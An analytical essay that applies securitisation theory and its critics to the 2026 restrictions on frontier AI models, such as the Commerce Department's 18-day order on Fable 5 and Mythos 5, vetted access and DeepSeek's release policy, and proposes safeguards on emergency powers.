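Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to describe leaders presenting an issue as a threat to survival and so winning acceptance for measures outside the ordinary rules. Of the 2026 restrictions, only the Commerce Department's order of 12 June comes close to this. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lasted 18 days. The others look more like risk management or company policy. However, some scholars think security powers grow mainly through such routine arrangements, and in their view more of the changes count as securitisation.

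### The theory and its critics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, a securitising actor, such as a minister, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, meaning whatever needs protection. The referent object is usually a state, but it can be a group of people or humanity as a whole. The actor asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or powers that bypass the usual procedures.

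Making the claim is only an attempt, or "securitising move". *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the field, quotes the book's condition that the issue becomes securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Suppose a minister tells parliament that a foreign AI model could shut down the power grid, and asks for the right to seize servers without a warrant. If parliament agrees, the minister has securitised the issue, even if the model later proves harmless; otherwise the attempt has failed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that success shows only that people found the claim persuasive.

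The audience is the least developed part of securitisation theory. Stritzel (2007) found several internal tensions in it, and other critics complain that it gives no clear way to recognise acceptance. Some researchers treat a policy change as the sign of acceptance, but policies often change gradually. Others look for the "enabling audience", whose consent gives the actor the power to act. Separating moral support from formal support also helps. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's vote for the invasion of Iraq without winning over British public opinion.

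A second group of scholars, including Didier Bigo and Thierry Balzacq, pays more attention to what officials do every day than to what leaders say. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) sets out this approach, in which police, border guards and intelligence services produce security through routine work, often without mentioning an emergency. Tugba Basaran gives the example of waiting zones inside airports, which look exceptional but often rest on ordinary laws. If this approach is right, the lack of emergency powers does not prove that an issue has stayed in ordinary politics.

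Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* draws a different distinction, between threats and risks. A threat causes harm directly, as an enemy preparing an attack does, and the response is to defend against it. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a poorly protected network, and the response is to take precautions. Corry's term for treating an issue as a risk is riskification. In ordinary politics, governments trade safety against other goods. Riskification treats an issue as more serious than that, but it doesn't require an enemy or an emergency.

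Alarming language by itself is weak evidence of securitisation. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a study of climate policy, found that people often describe climate change as an apocalypse but mostly respond with piecemeal technical measures and rarely with exceptional ones.

### How American institutions have talked about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American "speech acts", such as official reports, executive orders, scientists' statements and press articles. They marked passages with 30 codes, including "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. They began with codes from the theory and added others after a first reading.

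The government documents differed sharply. The table gives the share of all coded passages in two of them.

| Document | "Militarization" | "Regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI (2019) | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | 1.60% | 20.32% |

The commission mentioned China 696 times and described AI mainly as a contest with a rival. Biden's order dealt mostly with risks that agencies could manage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference partly to the institutions' jobs, since a security commission looks for adversaries. They also noticed that the threat-based documents came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones mostly from Biden's. But they had too few documents to be sure of this pattern, and one of Trump's orders focused on risk.

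Scientists more often named humanity as the thing in danger, a framing scholars call macrosecuritisation. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Macrosecuritisation can conflict with national security, because governments that fear each other may race to build the technology. But the two can also support each other. If the United States made its developers guard their weights against Chinese spies, those weights would also be harder for criminals to steal.

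The study is of limited use for judging the events of 2026. Its documents date from 2024 or earlier, its press articles come only from CNN and The New York Times, and it covers only the United States. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which employs both researchers, funded it. Most importantly, its counts measure how institutions described AI, not whether an audience accepted the description or what officials then did.

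Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a useful line between normal politics and securitisation. They argue that requiring developers to report their training runs and test results is normal politics, because governments regulate medicines and aircraft in similar ways. Having the government register, monitor and control every model above some level of capability would probably require securitisation first. None of the 2026 measures went that far.

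### Five measures compared

The table applies the 1998 criteria to the main measures of 2026. Its last column gives the classification that best fits each measure, though the theories differ on several.

| Measure | Did it suspend ordinary rules? | Who accepted it? | Did it end? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Largely: a private letter took effect at once and covered every foreign user | Anthropic obeyed; many experts objected | Yes, after 18 days, but Anthropic's new commitments remained | Exceptional measure with little acceptance |
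| Executive order of 2 June | No: developers can decline to take part | Each developer decides | No | Risk management |
| Proposed limits on Chinese models | No: most never took effect | Some officials and members of Congress; much of the industry resisted | Most stalled | Failed attempt |
| Vetted access | No: companies chose their customers | Users who joined or applied | No: it became a standing programme | Routine security practice |
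| DeepSeek's policy | No: the company made a rule for itself | DeepSeek's management | Unclear: the document disappeared from its site | Risk management |

The June order is the hardest to classify, because officials took an exceptional step before they had persuaded many people. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the actor, American national security was the thing to protect, and the danger was that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order also broke with the administration's own approach. Just Security noted that an executive order earlier that month had praised the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

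Whether anyone accepted the claim depends on the audience. Officials did, but more than 80 security experts publicly opposed the order, and members of both parties in Congress asked for an explanation. By that measure the attempt largely failed. The enabling audience gives a different answer. Congress had passed the export law in 2018, so Lutnick did not need anyone's fresh consent. The formal support was eight years old when Commerce used it, and Congress had given it without hearing any claim about these models. (No court decided whether the law stretched that far.)

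The practice-based view better explains how the order began, because officials took a licensing tool they had long used for chips and applied it to a chatbot in one evening, with no public argument. The 1998 theory better explains how it ended. Commerce withdrew the order after the public objections, although Fox Business reported that the withdrawal followed a review of the security concerns. The June order was a real exceptional measure, but it did not securitise AI development in general, because officials imposed it for a time without winning agreement that AI should be governed this way.

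The executive order of 2 June is a much clearer example of Corry's riskification. It deals with what future models might be able to do, offers early testing as a precaution, and doesn't require a licence. Bigo would probably look at who runs the process, since the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests. Bigo argues that security professionals gain influence by convincing others that they know more about the danger, and nobody outside the agency can check what it knows. If developers come to treat its findings as instructions, the voluntary process will work much like a licence. The June order gave them a reason to do so, but there is no evidence yet that they have.

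The proposed limits on Chinese models failed as an attempt at securitisation, and the claim behind them was not very strong. The main accusation against Moonshot AI was that it had copied an American model, which is a complaint more about unfair competition than survival. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies opposed broad restrictions, and the administration backed off. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* also objected to restricting American open-weight releases, because developers elsewhere would turn to Chinese models, which made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Researchers have mostly studied cases where securitisation succeeded, so failures like this deserve attention. Officials still wanted to slow Chinese developers, though. In November they tightened chip controls, a kind of rule companies were already used to,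 without first asking for public comment.

The theories differ most on vetted access. Under the 1998 theory, it is not securitisation. A company can be a securitising actor, and Anthropic warned of serious danger when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, but it had rated catastrophic risks as low, and a company may choose its customers without suspending any rule. Under the practice-based view, vetted access could be securitisation, because the programme checks identities, monitors users and sorts them into levels. The programme, which began in April as a head start for about 50 organisations, had also become a permanent application system by October.

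The practice-based view is right about how such arrangements become established, but it can apply the term "securitisation" too broadly. Banks also check identities and watch for suspicious behaviour, and calling this the securitisation of current accounts would not be very informative. A better test is whether security officials decide who gets access. Anthropic mostly decides for itself, but it reviews applications for its highest level of access with the US government, so that level comes closest to a security measure.

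DeepSeek's policy is the clearest case of risk management. The company names no enemy and declares no emergency. It will publish its strongest models only with a documented margin of safety, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list safety margins among the typical results of treating something as a risk. The policy also shows that a developer can reverse its default for its most capable models, withholding them unless safety is shown, without securitising anything. Such a rule alone therefore does not prove that AI has left ordinary politics.

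### How an emergency changes the default

An emergency can reverse the burden of proof even if nobody rewrites the rule. A restriction is worthwhile, on a simple calculation, if the chance of harm is greater than:

p = C / (H × s)

Here C is the cost of the restriction, H is the size of the harm and s is the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent. If the cost is 1 unit, the harm is 100 units and the restriction would prevent 30 per cent of it, the threshold at which the restriction becomes worthwhile is 3.3 per cent. If officials persuade people that the harm would be existential, with a size of 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.033 per cent, or one chance in 3,000.

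No test of a model can rule out a chance that small, so critics could almost always show enough danger to stop a release. Even if the written rule were still to publish unless danger is shown, the developer would in practice have to show that the model is safe before releasing it, which it could almost never do.

The calculation also depends on whether the restriction works, which people tend to forget to ask in an emergency. If similar models are already available, the restriction might prevent only 0.3 per cent of the harm. Even with the larger estimate of the damage, the chance of harm would then again have to exceed 3.3 per cent to justify the restriction. Anthropic's argument in June was mostly about this point, since other models could do what the bypass allowed.

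Emergencies also leave officials less time to check the facts. Six days after the June order, members of Congress were still asking whether rival models had the same ability, a question officials would normally settle before acting. Quick decisions are sometimes necessary, but they are more likely to rest on the first report officials receive.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The June letter did not give even Anthropic specific details of the concern, so the company best placed to check the claim had to guess what it was. Just Security wrote that such private orders leave the industry and the public "in the dark as to the true nature of the threat".

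Finally, emergency measures can outlast their cause. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may use securitisation to expand their power without good reason. Balzacq and colleagues give the example of governments that use soldiers for counter-terrorism at home. Once the army and the police have reorganised their work around this, the old division between them does not automatically return when the emergency ends.

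The June order only partly fits this pattern. It ended within three weeks, but Anthropic's new commitments remained, and other companies now knew that Commerce could do the same to them.

Risk management can last even longer because, while a government can announce that an attack is over, it can hardly announce that a danger is no longer possible. Corry notes the concern that thinking in terms of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk management because it allows cooperation and long-term planning, but they accept that it can make insecurity feel permanent. The June order provoked protests because thousands of customers lost a product on the same evening, and gradual additions to an application form will provoke fewer.

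### The case for acting early

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and still have a good reply, because nobody can recall published weights. If officials allow the release of a dangerous model, they may have no way to correct the mistake, whereas holding back a harmless one for 30 days delays its users by 30 days. Deliberation is valuable partly because people can change course afterwards, which they can't do once weights are published.

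The word "securitised" describes how people respond to a danger that may be real, so it does not refute a claim of danger. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, takes this as the starting point for a theory of when securitisation is morally justified, modelled on the ethics of war. Under this theory, only a real threat can justify breaking ordinary rules. The threat must endanger the survival or essential character of something that deserves protection, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and emergency measures must have a better chance of success than milder ones.

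Floyd also sets conditions for carrying out and ending securitisation. Officials must aim the measures only at the threat, choose the least harmful ones that work, and respect basic human rights. When the threat has passed, they must end the measures and take steps to avoid a repeat. Ideally, they also announce the end publicly. If the securitisation was unjust from the start, they must end it immediately.

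On the public evidence, the June order does not meet these conditions. A foreign power with the full abilities of Mythos might well be a threat of the right kind, but the bypass Amazon found did not provide those abilities. The order was also unlikely to remove the danger it was based on, since people could get the same help from other models. A short deadline for repairing the safeguard would have harmed fewer users. In Commerce's favour, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Lutnick publicly announced the order's end. Officials may also have had secret evidence that would change this verdict, but outsiders cannot give them credit for it without seeing it.

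The case would be stronger for an open-weight model. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model on Monday that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, which no available model can do. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that emergency action is permissible when the evidence suggests it is the best option, but usually becomes a duty only after milder measures have failed. There are exceptions, such as a government under attack from ballistic missiles, which does not have to try diplomacy first.

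Publishing the weights on Monday resembles the missiles in that no milder measure would work afterwards. But there is still time before Monday to ask the developer for a delay and to test the model. This supports a short compulsory pause if the developer refuses, but gives much weaker support to an indefinite ban. Irreversibility isn't enough on its own, because releasing a harmless model is just as irreversible. Officials still need evidence about what this model can do.

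Critics of restriction need evidence too. Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to Floyd in the same symposium, compares securitisation with moral panic, another term that implies an overreaction without proving one. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses the word "panic" but also offers evidence. It reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of Mythos on the same code. If so, withholding Mythos left much of its capability available through other models.

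This evidence is useful but limited. The firms searched code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may be easier than finding a new target. They also had the expertise to make several models work together, which an unskilled attacker lacks. The R Street Institute makes a stronger point when it asks whether a restriction controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Limiting easy use can still be worthwhile for a few months, but it would rarely justify emergency measures.

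### Safeguards on emergency powers

Floyd's conditions would be hard to apply during a crisis. Loader points out that officials often deny securitising anything, so they may dispute whether the conditions apply to them. Rules are easier to agree on beforehand, when nobody knows which company they will affect.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend that the US government write plans for particular emergencies, including one in which people get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Each plan would name the events that trigger a response and the agency responsible for each part, and officials would practise the plans in regular drills. A drill might have revealed June's main dispute in advance, which was whether a bypass counts as an emergency if other models already offer the same help.

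Published criteria would also let developers know what to fix. Just Security asked Commerce to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. But developers might aim for a score just below the limit, and a fixed limit soon becomes outdated. Regular reviews would help with both problems, as long as officials announce a new limit before they apply it.

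Expiry dates work well for hosted models. If a restriction lapses too early, the government can impose it again and the developer can switch the model off. With open weights, a single lapse lets the developer publish them, which can't be undone, so officials will always be tempted to renew. A good rule would therefore require new evidence for each renewal and limit the total length of the pause. A 30-day pause with two renewals would last 90 days, close to the 93-day lag between the leading closed models and the best open-weight model in early December. By then, someone else may well have published an equivalent model, and a longer pause would protect few people from hacking. A biological danger could justify a higher limit, because defences take years to develop.

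An appeal has to be fast to be useful, a principle reflected in the Freedman rules on film censorship. The reviewer would also have to be independent and able to see secret evidence, or the government could win by classifying its reasons. Customers should also be able to make their case, because a hospital that loses access to a model may suffer more than the company that sells it.

The same safeguards are useful when companies restrict access. Allowing appeals to an outside body against Anthropic's decisions on vetted access would take some control away from the company, but it would give defenders more reason to rely on its models.

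These safeguards don't have to slow the first response. Officials could order a pause at once, give the developer their reasons within a day or two, and defend them before an independent reviewer within a week. The review could come before the restriction for a hosted model, except in the most urgent cases, but the pause has to come first when a developer is about to publish weights.
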